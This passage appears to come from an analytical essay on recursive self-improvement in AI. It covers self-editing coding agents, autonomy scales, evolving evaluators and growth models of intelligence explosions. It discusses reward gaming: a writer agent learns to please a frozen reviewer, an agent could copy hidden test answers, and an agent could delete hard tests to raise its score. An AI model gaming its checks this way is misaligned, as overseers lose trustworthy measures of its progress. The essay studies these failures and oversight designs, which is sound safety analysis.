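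These tests changed the model but kept the same benchmark, so they provide little evidence about new tasks. Liu and colleagues changed both in one test. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro the scaffold that had evolved on 60 Polyglot tasks, and the model solved 96.9% of the full benchmark. But they did not report the model's Polyglot score with the initial scaffold, so the result does not show how much the evolved scaffold helped.

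### Other domains

The Darwin Gödel Machine's method works poorly outside coding unless people adapt it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues applied it unchanged to the paper-acceptance and robot-reward tasks, and its median test score was 0.0 on both. When they rewrote its instruction procedure by hand for each task, it scored 0.590 and 0.348. The hyperagents scored higher than this adapted version, at 0.710 and 0.372, but the differences were not statistically significant.

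The robot task also tested transfer within a domain. During the search, the agents wrote rewards for walking forward. In the test, they had to write a reward that would make the robot raise its torso as high as possible, which requires jumping. The hyperagents almost always found rewards that led to jumping, while the hand-adapted system often produced rewards that only made the robot stand tall.

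Skill at improving can also carry over to a new domain. After learning on tasks involving papers and robots, the hyperagents' improver did well on olympiad mathematics grading, even without the task agent that had evolved alongside it. Agents from the hand-adapted system had a median imp@50 of 0.0 when moved to the same task. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the hand-adapted system's earlier gains had relied on its hand-written adaptations.

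It is less clear how much the hyperagents' improver helps a system that already works. Zhang and colleagues gave a transferred improver a strong human-designed grader and ran the system for 200 iterations. On the full grading benchmark, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601, while average error fell only slightly, from 0.178 to 0.175. They did not report a run with the same grader and the original improver, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the transferred improver's earlier experience.

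### From solving tasks to making improvements

Liu and colleagues tested whether skill at coding brings skill at self-editing by having Qwen3-Coder-Next, a model trained specially for coding, improve its own scaffold. The model is larger than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and they describe it as similar in coding ability but weaker at general reasoning. With the Mendel Gödel Machine and the same budget, its score on 60 SWE-bench tasks rose from 33.3% to 41.7%. Liu and colleagues conclude that a good edit depends on first working out why the agent failed, and that coding ability does not ensure that a model can do this.

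The explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The specialist's low final score mostly reflects its low starting score. It gained five tasks, and the general model gained six, going from 68.3% to 78.3% in the main results. The appendix with the comparison gives the general model a final score of 61.7% instead, without explaining the difference. A better test would give both models the same starting agent and use a third model to solve the tasks, so that only the model editing the agent differed.

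### Whether skill at AI research is enough

Whether gains are general matters most for explosive improvement. One view is that recursion can go far only in a system with broad ability, because designing a mind draws on many skills, such as choosing a problem, designing an experiment, noticing when a benchmark is misleading, and deciding how to use limited computing power. A system that improves at only one of these will soon be held back by the others. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar effect in the economy, where tasks that still require people could become bottlenecks as AI takes over the rest. They add that bottlenecks increase the pressure to automate those tasks.

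The opposing view is that skill at AI research is enough. This view underlies the idea of a "software-only" intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep finding better algorithms without needing more or better chips. A system could be bad at law and poetry and still build a successor that is better at AI research. Chalmers's argument allows for this, because it can start from a single capacity that amplifies itself.

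Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing available for AI, adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms, grows about 11-fold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from more spending and 3 from better algorithms. They cite Eth and Davidson (2025), among others, for higher estimates. A system skilled only at software research could directly speed up algorithmic progress. If it doubled the pace of that progress, the factor of 3 would become 9 and the total would grow about 34-fold a year. A single doubling would not show that an explosion was under way, because the pace would have to keep rising.

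Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as exceeding what groups of people can do across a very broad range of tasks. That is a standard for the end of recursive self-improvement, and a system might start with much narrower abilities. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which abilities the loop needs to keep going.

A system that improves only at coding falls short on either view. The reason is easiest to see in a simplified model that Liu and colleagues use to analyze self-editing. They treat a scaffold as a collection of parts, some of them faulty. If a failed task depends on *k* parts, only one of which is faulty, an editor that sees only that failure has a 1 in *k* chance of picking the right part. If it then repairs a faulty part with probability *s*,

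**chance of a successful edit = *s* / *k***

Suppose *k* is 5 and *s* is 0.5, so one edit in ten succeeds. Better coding can raise the success rate to at most one in five, because *s* cannot exceed 1. Better diagnosis can raise it further. If the editor compares two failures that share a cause, it has to consider only the parts that both tasks use. In a scaffold of 100 parts, that leaves about 1.16 candidates on average, and the success rate rises to about 43% with no improvement in coding. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, which used more cautious numbers, comparing attempts at most doubled the success rate.

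In this model, a coding-only system can be recursive for a while, because a version that codes better also makes better edits. The recursion stops helping once its repairs are reliable. Real agents may get around this limit by writing new tools as well as repairing old ones. The hyperagents' score-tracking code, for example, uses coding skill to improve diagnosis. But the hyperagents first had to recognize that tracking scores would help, and a coding benchmark does not directly measure that kind of judgment.

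The narrow view is easier to defend for a system that can do the whole job of AI research, including diagnosis and the choice of problems. These experiments do not test that case, because their loops selected agents for coding, office work, engineering design, paper review or robot rewards, and people supplied the research question each time.

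## Independence from human choices

People choose a self-rewriting agent's research question, benchmark and base model, decide when to stop, and sometimes fix the agent when it breaks. The fifth condition, independence from human selection, concerns how much of this the loop can do by itself. The strict definitions of recursive self-improvement require this independence, but most of the intermediate ones do not.

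### Eight choices behind the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues write that the Darwin Gödel Machine reached its scores through "fully autonomous self-improvement without human intervention". Its algorithm has no step for a person, so this is a fair description of what happens during a run. But people settled a great deal before each run began and after it ended:

| Choice | What the researchers decided | What they left to the loop |
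|---|---|---|
| Goal | Better general coding ability, written into a fixed prompt for diagnosing failures | Which weakness to repair |
| Benchmark | SWE-bench Verified or Polyglot, and which tasks from each | Nothing |
| Rule for choosing parents | A formula that favors high scores and few children | The random draw |
| Budget | 80 new agents per run, with time limits | How an agent uses its time on an edit |
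| Base model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and o1 | Nothing |
| When to stop | After 80 iterations | Nothing |
| Which result to release | The code and logs, with safeguards, and no use of the agents in real projects | Which agent scored highest |
| Repairs | A rule that discards any agent that can no longer edit code | Fixing a working agent's weaknesses |

People also chose which benchmark tasks to use. Every new agent first faced ten SWE-bench tasks, all from Django, a framework for building websites. The 200 tasks in the longest test came from only three open-source projects. An edit that helped with Django therefore had a better chance of surviving than one that helped with other projects.

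The diagnosis prompt contains the researchers' own advice on building agents. It tells the model to avoid details specific to one project, to let the agent decide when to use a tool, and never to write endless loops. It also includes the hidden tests for the failed task, so an agent could have cheated by copying the answers into its code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

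Replacing the rule for choosing parents with one that always picks the best agent cut the SWE-bench score from 50.0% to 39.7%. Keeping the original rule but having the initial agent write every edit cut it to 39.0%. On Polyglot, the same two changes cut the score from 38.0% to 30.0% and 28.0%, respectively. So the rule for choosing parents, which people wrote and the agent cannot change, mattered about as much as letting the agent become a better editor.

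This comparison is rough because the budgets differed. A SWE-bench run cost about $10,000 with the frozen editor and about $22,000 with the full system, probably in part because more of the full system's agents still worked and went on to longer tests. Some of the advantage credited to self-improvement may therefore come from extra testing.

During a run, no person proposes, accepts or rejects an edit, which satisfies the fifth condition as the first section states it. People make choices between runs. For example, after looking at the noise in preliminary runs, Zhang and colleagues set 40% as the score an agent needs to get a longer test. They also chose a simple starting agent so that improvement would be easy to see.

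### Three ways to grade autonomy

Since few loops are wholly independent or wholly dependent, several groups grade them.

The survey by Chen and colleagues grades loops by whether the person validating changes is in the loop, on the loop, or absent, in which case the loop is closed. Suppose the example coding agent rewrites its search tool. If an engineer must approve the edit, the engineer is in the loop. If the edit only has to pass the bug reports' hidden tests, and the engineer reviews just the finished agent before customers get it, the engineer is on the loop. If the new version goes to customers as soon as it passes the tests, the loop is closed.

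The Darwin Gödel Machine is hard to place on this scale. It adds each working agent to its archive without human review, as a closed loop would. But the researchers monitored the code changes and decided what to do with the finished agents, which puts people on the loop. The system's classification depends on whether "applying" an improvement means using it within the search or in the outside world.

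Chen and colleagues classify systems both on this scale and by what they improve: their behavior while in use, their training, their evaluator, or the research process. Closed loops are rare in every category, and rarest in automated research. The survey sorted papers by keywords in titles and abstracts, so its results are approximate. They also note that outsiders can see only the work that leading laboratories publish, so the survey could miss the most autonomous systems.

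Anthropic's five stages are defined by who does the work, ranging from people writing all the code to AI systems building their own successors. Chen and colleagues place most of the technical literature at the third and fourth stages, where agents write code and, by the fourth, delegate tasks to other agents. A laboratory could reach the fourth stage and still have a person approve every result.

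Anthropic also rates its AI research and development by autonomy level. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that 26% of the work was at this level in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the ratings may be biased in Claude's favor. A constant bias would not easily explain such a steep rise, but a change in the rating models or in the mix of tasks might. The figure also doesn't show whether the decisions that direct the AL4 work fall in the other 74%.

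OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". The term means a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Such a system could do nearly all the hours of work in a project without choosing any of the project's aims.

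These scales can rank the same system differently. The Darwin Gödel Machine is more independent than OpenAI's intern in that nobody directs its individual edits, but the intern does a much wider range of work. Calling a loop "90% autonomous" would mean little without specifying whether the 90% refers to hours, edits, approvals or goals.

### Repairs that recur in every cycle

Wang's robotics study shows why human repairs are worth counting separately. People made about two repairs for every skill change that the loop accepted. Changes kept passing their tests for 123 rounds, but the robot never completed its target task.

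Human repairs make it harder to tell how much the loop achieved on its own. If a person fixes two things for each change that survives, that person is responsible for part of any improvement. Lenat faced the same problem with EURISKO and credited himself with 60% of its victory in the war game.

Recurring repairs also limit how fast a loop can run, whereas choosing a benchmark once, before the run, does not. Suppose each cycle of the coding agent takes ten hours of computing and one hour of an engineer's time. Making the computing 100 times faster would shorten the cycle from 11 hours to 1.1, only a tenfold speedup. Even with instant computing, each cycle would still take the engineer's hour, so the loop could run at most 11 times as fast.

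Human help given once matters less to the claim that self-improvement will be explosive than help that every cycle needs. A person who sets up a loop and leaves may have shaped everything it does, but does not slow it down. The number of human repairs per accepted change is therefore more informative than a statement that the loop is mostly automatic.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

In most self-rewriting agents, people choose the evaluator and the agent cannot change it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the evaluator evolves too.

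The system keeps an archive in which each entry holds several programs. In the experiment on scientific papers, one program writes papers, another reviews them, and an improver edits both as well as itself. The search uses the reviewers' verdicts to decide which writers are promising. If reviewers could change at any time, a writer's score might rise only because its reviewer had become more lenient. The system therefore changes reviewers in a controlled way:

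1. It freezes one reviewer, which grades all the writers for a period called an epoch.
2. Meanwhile, it tests new reviewers on a fixed set of papers that people have already accepted or rejected.
3. At set checkpoints, it replaces the frozen reviewer if a challenger does better on that set. The existing reviewer wins ties.
4. After a replacement, it erases the scores that the old reviewer gave and grades the old papers again when the search returns to them.

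The comparison in step 3 takes account of how much evidence there is. If a reviewer has judged *S* papers correctly and *F* incorrectly, its score is

**the 5th percentile of Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*)**

The Beta distribution describes which accuracy rates are plausible given those results, so the score is a cautious estimate of accuracy. A challenger that got 8 of 10 papers right would score about 0.53. An existing reviewer that got 75 of 100 right would score about 0.67, so it would not be replaced, despite its lower success rate.

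People still choose the fixed papers, the checkpoints, the base model, the budget and the scoring software. The system now proposes the evaluators, but people's past decisions determine which proposals win. Iacob and colleagues also prove that there can be at most *N* replacements if the fixed set contains *N* equally weighted items and every comparison uses exact scores on all of them, because each replacement must get at least one more item right.

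Replacing the reviewer did prevent one kind of failure. In a test that kept the same reviewer throughout, the writer learned to produce papers that the reviewer would accept, until it accepted all 75 validation papers. That reviewer judged 78.2% of the fixed papers correctly, while reviewers from runs that allowed replacement reached between 91% and 95%. The papers were not necessarily good, but the score could not rise any further, so it could no longer guide the search.

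A panel of four AI reviewers compared writers from different runs by judging 100 papers from each. It accepted 21.8% of papers by the writer from a search with a fixed evaluator, and 38.8% of papers by a writer that the new system found with a similar amount of computing. The best writer, found with about five times as much computing, reached 40.5%. Both new writers beat the fixed-evaluator writer with all four reviewers, three of which came from outside the new system, so the gain did not come only from pleasing one reviewer.

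But the reviewers disagreed, with one accepting 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepting 86% of them. No human expert read the papers, so the experiment shows that the writers became better at convincing AI reviewers, but the quality of their papers remains uncertain.

Iacob and colleagues also intervened to correct the reviewers' bias toward AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted these papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The researchers therefore collected the AI-written papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at about the same rate. The researchers judged this worth a loss of accuracy on papers with known decisions, from 88% for the more lenient reviewer to 80% for the new one.

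In coding, where tests can check the evaluator's influence, the improvement is small. On a benchmark of long programming tasks, the new system's agent solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the fixed-evaluator agent solved 21 (75.0%).

### Should autonomy be part of the definition?

The best reason to include autonomy among the criteria is that, without it, the label can credit the system with its developers' work. A skilled team could take a mediocre agent's proposals, discard nearly all of them, rewrite the rest, and produce a better agent every month. Calling this recursive *self*-improvement would stretch the word "self", unless the team counted as part of the system. Autonomy is also central to the old worry that people will no longer limit the pace of AI progress.

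Treating autonomy as a separate scale also has advantages. Suppose the developers of a recursive agent add a button that a person must press to approve each edit, and the person always presses it. Under a strict definition that requires autonomy, the agent might no longer count as recursive, although it writes exactly the same edits. Its classification would then depend more on how people use it than on what it can do.

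Researchers can also measure whether an improver has gotten better when people help it. In a swap test, they could give the earlier and later improvers the same engineer for the same number of hours. If the later one produced better agents, the improvement would be recursive in the middle sense, with a known amount of human help. The engineer might learn during the first trial and skew the comparison, so a careful study would use different engineers or vary the order.

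Good's argument does not clearly favor either side. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people *need* to make, which implies that progress could continue without them. But he did not say that progress must continue without human help to count as an explosion. In his 1962 version, engineers still teach the machine and set its task.

For the recursive claim, a separate scale for human contribution seems more useful, because it distinguishes how much people helped from whether the improver got better. The explosive claim, however, has to include the amount of human help, because if each cycle needs a fixed amount of human work, the number of available people eventually limits the pace.

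### Changing the evaluator and losing the outside check

In the census by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 14 of the 90 studies that call their own systems recursively self-improving let the system change its evaluator. Eight of those 14 state no outside reference for checking the changes.

An evaluator helps produce improvements because it decides which edits survive. Suppose the coding agent adds tests for empty files to its bug reports. Its score may fall from 48 to 45, since some of its old patches now fail, but later cycles will keep better edits. If the agent deletes the ten hardest tests instead, its score may rise while its later edits get worse. In both cases, the loop's own score moves in the opposite direction from the quality of its later edits. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this problem criterion drift, meaning that scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale.

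Researchers could detect the difference with a version of the swap test. They would start two loops from the same agent, with the same improver and budget, but use the old evaluator to choose edits in one loop and the new evaluator in the other. They would then score both final agents on a separate test that neither loop could change. If the new evaluator led to a better agent, the system would have improved its means of improvement.

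The Red Queen experiments provide weaker evidence of the same kind. In a test on proof writing, the best prover from a run with the full method scored 3.60 out of 7 (95% interval 2.55 to 4.67), and the best from a run without evaluator replacement scored 2.64 (1.74 to 3.55). The intervals overlap, and AI graders did the scoring. The two runs also worked on different agents after the start, as in a frozen-improver comparison.

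Letting a system edit its evaluator can make it more recursive, but removing every outside check does not make its edits any better, and it leaves no way to tell whether they are. A fixed reference can hold a good evaluator back, though, which is an argument for loosening the check. If a reviewer became better than the people who accepted or rejected the reference papers, it would sometimes disagree with them, and the Red Queen system would count those disagreements as errors. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that gains beyond the reference must come from objectives added on top of it.

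One way around the problem is to separate two uses of a reference. It can serve as a gate that limits which evaluators the loop may use, or as an audit that measures the results without feeding them back into the loop. With only the audit, the evaluators could move beyond past human decisions, and researchers could still see whether the final agents did better on tests with clear answers.

That arrangement also gives up some control, because a gate can stop a bad evaluator before it shapes later agents, while an audit only reveals the damage afterward. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a design in which one part of the system, which the agent cannot modify, can evaluate and halt the rest. People would still make at least one choice from the list in such a design, the conditions under which the loop stops.

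## The mathematics that separates recursive from explosive improvement

Progress can slow to a halt even when a loop runs without people and its improver gets better every cycle. Whether this happens depends on the sixth condition, returns per cycle.

### Gains that change by a constant ratio

Suppose the first cycle adds 10 points of ability, on a scale with no maximum, and each later cycle adds *q* times as much as the one before. After *n* cycles the total gain is

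**10 + 10*q* + 10*q*² + … + 10*q*ⁿ⁻¹ = 10 × (1 − *q*ⁿ) / (1 − *q*)**

If *q* is exactly 1, the formula does not apply and the total is 10*n*. If *q* is below 1, *q*ⁿ shrinks toward zero and the total approaches a ceiling of 10 / (1 − *q*).

| Ratio *q* | First four gains | Total after 5 cycles | Total after 10 cycles | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 19.4 | 20.0 | Approaches 20 |
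| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 | 41.0 | 65.1 | Approaches 100 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 100 | Grows by equal steps |
| 1.5 | 10, 15, 22.5, 33.8 | 131.9 | 1,133 | Grows by ever larger steps |

The two histories of the invented coding agent had ratios of 0.5 and 1.5. At 0.5, the agent would start by solving 40 bug reports and level off at 56.

A loop with a low ratio *q* can still be recursive. Suppose the gain from a cycle is the improver's skill divided by the difficulty of the remaining improvements, and each cycle makes the improver 20% more skillful. Every version would then beat its predecessor in a swap test. If the remaining improvements also become twice as hard each cycle, *q* is 1.2 / 2 = 0.6, and the total never passes 25. If the improver never changed, *q* would be 0.5 and the limit would be 20, so recursion adds only 5 points. If the difficulty rose by only 10% per cycle, *q* would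 be about 1.09 for the same improver, and its gains would grow.

In a real loop, the ratio between successive gains may vary, and shrinking gains do not always imply a ceiling. If cycle *n* adds 10/*n*, the gains are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on, and the total eventually passes any level. But it takes more than 12,000 cycles to pass 100, while a loop that adds 10 every cycle reaches 100 in ten cycles.

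### Bostrom's formula and Yudkowsky's reinvestment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the same contest between effort and difficulty in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, gives his formula:

**rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance**

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. If people supply constant effort and recalcitrance stays the same, the system's intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If the system does the work itself, with effort proportional to its intelligence, growth becomes exponential. But if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel and growth is linear again, even though the system puts more effort into improving itself every year.

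The formula helps organize the question, but it predicts nothing until someone measures recalcitrance separately from progress. Otherwise, anyone can explain slow progress afterward by saying that recalcitrance must have been high.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats self-improvement as an investment problem. A system that gains cognitive ability can use it to find further improvements, and the question is how much more ability it gains by doing so. Suppose researchers raise a system's ability by 10 points, the system uses those points to find 7 more, and it uses those 7 to find another 4.9. This is the ratio model with *q* at 0.7, and the total gain approaches 33.3 points. Reinvestment more than triples the researchers' original gain, but progress stops soon after the researchers stop working. If the first 10 points had led to 11 more, *q* would be 1.1 and improvement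 would continue without the researchers.

Yudkowsky discussed evidence such as human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs, and found that people could read it in conflicting ways. He proposed that each side write down its return-on-investment curves, so that each would have to state which curves it thought history had ruled out.

### The growth law

Economists had a ready-made curve of this kind. In 1995, Charles Jones published a model of innovation in which research becomes harder as knowledge accumulates. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives its central equation, where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the amount of research labor, and d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which *A* rises:

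**d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)**

The constant *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The other two symbols decide the outcome:

- ***λ*** measures how much faster research goes with more researchers. If *λ* is 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress 1.68 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- ***β*** measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Each time *A* doubles, the percentage growth that a fixed number of researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 2^*β*. If *β* is 1, it halves.

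Now suppose that AI does the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop in two steps: better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds still better systems. To put this into the equation, let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *C* a fixed amount of computing power. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Substituting this gives

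**d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × (*C* × *A*)^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*) = *c* × *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)**

where *c* stands for the constant *δ* × *C*^*λ*. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, which is *c* × *A*^(*λ*−*β*). As software improves, the growth rate therefore falls if *λ* is less than *β*, stays constant if they are equal, and rises if *λ* is greater.

The table shows one example of each case. All three start at *A* = 1 with *λ* = 0.75 and a growth rate of 50% a year (*c* = 0.5), and differ only in *β*:

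| Year | *λ* below *β* (*β* = 1) | *λ* equal to *β* (*β* = 0.75) | *λ* above *β* (*β* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | (1 + *t*/8)⁴ | *e*^(*t*/2) | 1 / (1 − *t*/8)⁴ |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.65 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 6 | 9.4 | 20.1 | 256 |
| 8 | 16 | 54.6 | Infinite |

The first column shows power-law growth, whose percentage growth rate falls over time. The second shows exponential growth, and the third shows growth that reaches infinity at a fixed date. After one year, the three are almost indistinguishable.

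All three columns describe recursive improvement. In every column, AI researchers running on level 2 software would work 1.68 times as fast as those running on level 1 software, given the same computers and the same starting software to improve. That factor depends only on *λ*, so a swap test can show that *λ* is above zero. This is enough for recursion, but explosive growth requires *λ* to be above *β*. Chalmers's proportionality thesis, applied to successive generations, assumes that *λ* is at least equal to *β*.

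Economists say growth is accelerating only when the percentage growth rate rises, which is a stricter standard than the ratio model's. In the second column, each year's gain is larger than the last, as it is when *q* is above 1, but the percentage growth rate stays constant, so economists would not call it accelerating.

Ord does not expect anything to become infinite, and suspects that nobody in the field does. He treats the date as a sign that the model must break down before then. A hyperbola, the curve in the third column, could still describe much of the growth. He calls this a model of an "efficiency explosion" because *A* measures how many AI researchers the computers can run, not how intelligent they are. AI systems could also do research to increase intelligence, so he considers the model something of a lower bound.

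### The reproduction number and the elasticity condition

Two papers from 2026 arrive at the same threshold by other routes. Burtsev borrows the idea of a reproduction number, which in epidemiology is the number of people that each infected person goes on to infect. For AI research it is

**R = *χ* × *a* / *σ***

Here *a* is how strongly an improvement in AI raises later research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that effect that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles if R is above 1, and its effect dies away if R is below 1.

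The growth law is a special case. When the logarithm of *A* measures ability and nothing is lost along the way, *a* equals *λ* and *σ* equals *β*, so the reproduction number R is *λ*/*β*. It is 0.75, 1 and 1.5 in the three columns of the table.

Cunningham and colleagues state their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in terms of an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The condition is that a 1% rise in software efficiency, through all its effects combined, speeds up the discovery of improvements by more than 1%. In the growth law, existing ideas contribute 1 − *β* to the total elasticity and the AI workforce contributes *λ*, so the total is above 1 exactly when *λ* is above *β*.

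The agreement suggests the algebra is right, but it isn't independent evidence that an explosion will occur, because all three versions describe the same feedback. The two newer versions are more useful because they let the quantities change as AI improves. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, R starts at 0.75, rises to about 1.06 as more of each gain passes through the loop, and falls again as progress becomes harder. This brief period just above the threshold of 1, together with the weaker feedback before and after it, shortens the time to human-level AI from 24 years to 12.9. Even a scenario in which R never reaches 1 shortens it by 2.7 years. The inputs are assumptions, so these figures aren't forecasts, but they show that a loop can speed up progress substantially without being explosive.

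Whether a system crosses the threshold also depends on what counts as part of it. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own and gains another 0.4 from every unit of improvement at the other. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so progress amplifies even though it would not at either laboratory alone.

### The time each cycle takes

The growth law treats improvement as continuous, but a laboratory can't use a better model until it has finished building it. Ord therefore models separate cycles and calls each cycle's length its generation time. If cycles can never be shorter than some minimum, only a limited number fit into any period. Ability then can't reach infinity by a fixed date, however much each cycle adds, though it can still grow faster than exponentially.

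Improvement can reach infinity in a finite time only if the cycles shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined computers doing the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. On that timetable, even a loop that adds the same 10 points every cycle would pass every level within four years.

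Ord thinks it highly unlikely that cycles can become arbitrarily short. He finds it plausible that growth will speed up while AI takes over the research and shortens the cycles, continue at a faster but constant percentage rate once the cycles reach their minimum length, and finally level off. The loops he lists range from decades for a new generation of chipmaking machinery to months for training a model and seconds for redesigning a scaffold. He expects an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold around an unchanging model to make some gains and then run out of them.

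### Fixed computing power and slow experiments

The derivation above holds computing power constant but assumes that extra AI researchers always have useful work to do. If each idea needs an experiment, and the computers can run only so many experiments a day, adding researchers mostly lengthens the wait to run them. In the growth law, *λ* would then fall toward zero as *A* rises, and a loop that began above the threshold would drop below it.

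An article from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, raises a related objection. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, but this holds only while there are enough separate, useful tasks for all of them. The article still says that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues show how uneven progress can produce a "growth spurt" that ends. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but even infinite efficiency would cut it only to 50. Overall efficiency can therefore at most double unless AI starts to improve the first process as well.

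Software improvements may also need more computing to be useful. Research that Cunningham and colleagues discuss found that past advances in algorithms helped most in large training runs. They consider an extreme case in which capability equals *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *T* is training computing. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* through better software increases capability only until it reaches 10,000. But the historical pattern may exist because laboratories were buying more computers every year and so looked for algorithms that suited large runs, and they might have found different algorithms if their supply of computing had been fixed.

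Nobody has settled how far AI labor can replace experiments. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite tried to estimate this from changes in relative prices, but its findings were inconclusive.

Computing power need not stay fixed, however, because better AI earns money that buys more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this loop and finds that growth becomes explosive if technological and economic feedback together overcome diminishing returns. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. An analysis from Forethought, a research nonprofit, considers three loops separately and gives about a 50% chance that better software alone could sustain acceleration, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for the production of more chips.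 These probabilities are judgments. The loops rated most likely to sustain acceleration also depend on factories, which take a long time to build.

### How the scale of measurement changes the answer

The ratio *q* depends on the scale, and a benchmark that ends at 100% almost guarantees that it will eventually fall. Suppose an agent's success rate goes from 50% to 90% and then to 99% over two cycles:

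| Measure | Start | After cycle 1 | After cycle 2 | Gains | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 90% | 99% | 40, then 9 | 0.23 |
| Logarithm of the odds of success | 0 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 0.95, then 1.04 | 1.1 |
| Average attempts per failure | 2 | 10 | 100 | 8, then 90 | 11 |

The same record of progress can show shrinking, nearly equal or rapidly growing gains, depending on the measure. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of players. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

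Ord shows that some conclusions hold when the scale changes. If a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm, but growth that is faster than exponential for the quantity may not be for its logarithm. An infinite value can still mean little if the measure is narrow. The average number of attempts per failure becomes infinite when an agent stops failing, which only means that it has mastered that kind of task. Ord makes the same point about METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability.

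Burtsev avoids the 100% limit by tracking how cheaply AI can complete a fixed set of research tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues avoid it by tracking how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. Cunningham and colleagues also need a measure of capability, but stretching its scale doesn't affect their threshold. If the same software improvement counts as two points instead of one, each point is worth half as much to research, so the number of points times the value of each is unchanged. The weakness of both approaches is that AI could become much cheaper at today's tasks without becoming able to do harder ones.

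### Accelerating and merely fast

Progress can be rapid without being explosive, because speed and acceleration are separate properties. In the growth law, doubling the computing power *C* multiplies *c* by 1.68 when *λ* is 0.75. Everything then happens 1.68 times as fast, and the date when the third column reaches infinity moves from year 8 to about year 4.8. But *λ* − *β* stays the same, so loops in the first column still slow down.

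Authors also differ on what counts as explosive. Davidson and colleagues call growth explosive when it is faster than exponential, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Progress can meet the first definition without meeting the second. In Ord's example, a measure grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, the growth rate rises forever, but the measure is finite on every date.

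A few cycles of data are not enough to tell which course a loop will take, because the outcome depends on how *λ*, *β* and the generation time change later. Ord treats a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and recommends that laboratories also report their generation times.

Progress can be dangerous without accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and progress otherwise followed the same curve, a decade's worth of advances would arrive every year. Ord thinks this could bring many of the same dangers as explosive improvement, since safety research and public institutions would have a tenth of the time to respond.

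## Measured returns in agents and laboratories

Researchers have published cycle-by-cycle gains for only a few self-improving systems, and in most of those the gains shrink. The most detailed outside estimate for a whole laboratory is that progress has roughly doubled in speed. The two results come from very different loops and measurements.

### Gains from cycle to cycle

One useful series comes from MetaRSI, the system that can change its data, scaffold and weights. Tan and colleagues call each cycle a term. A term starts with records of the system's own attempts at tasks, continues through a scheduled series of changes, and ends with a sealed evaluation and a new release. In the second term, the updated improver beat the original one in the swap test, and both gained much less by the fifth term:

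| Improver | Gain in term 2 | Gain in term 5 | Average ratio per term | Further gain implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated | 7.2 | 1.4 | 0.58 | 1.9 |
| Original | 4.9 | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.8 |

The gain fell from 7.2 to 1.4 points over three steps, so the average ratio between successive gains is (1.4 / 7.2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.58. If this ratio stayed the same, the updated improver's later gains would total 1.4 × 0.58 / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 1.9 points.

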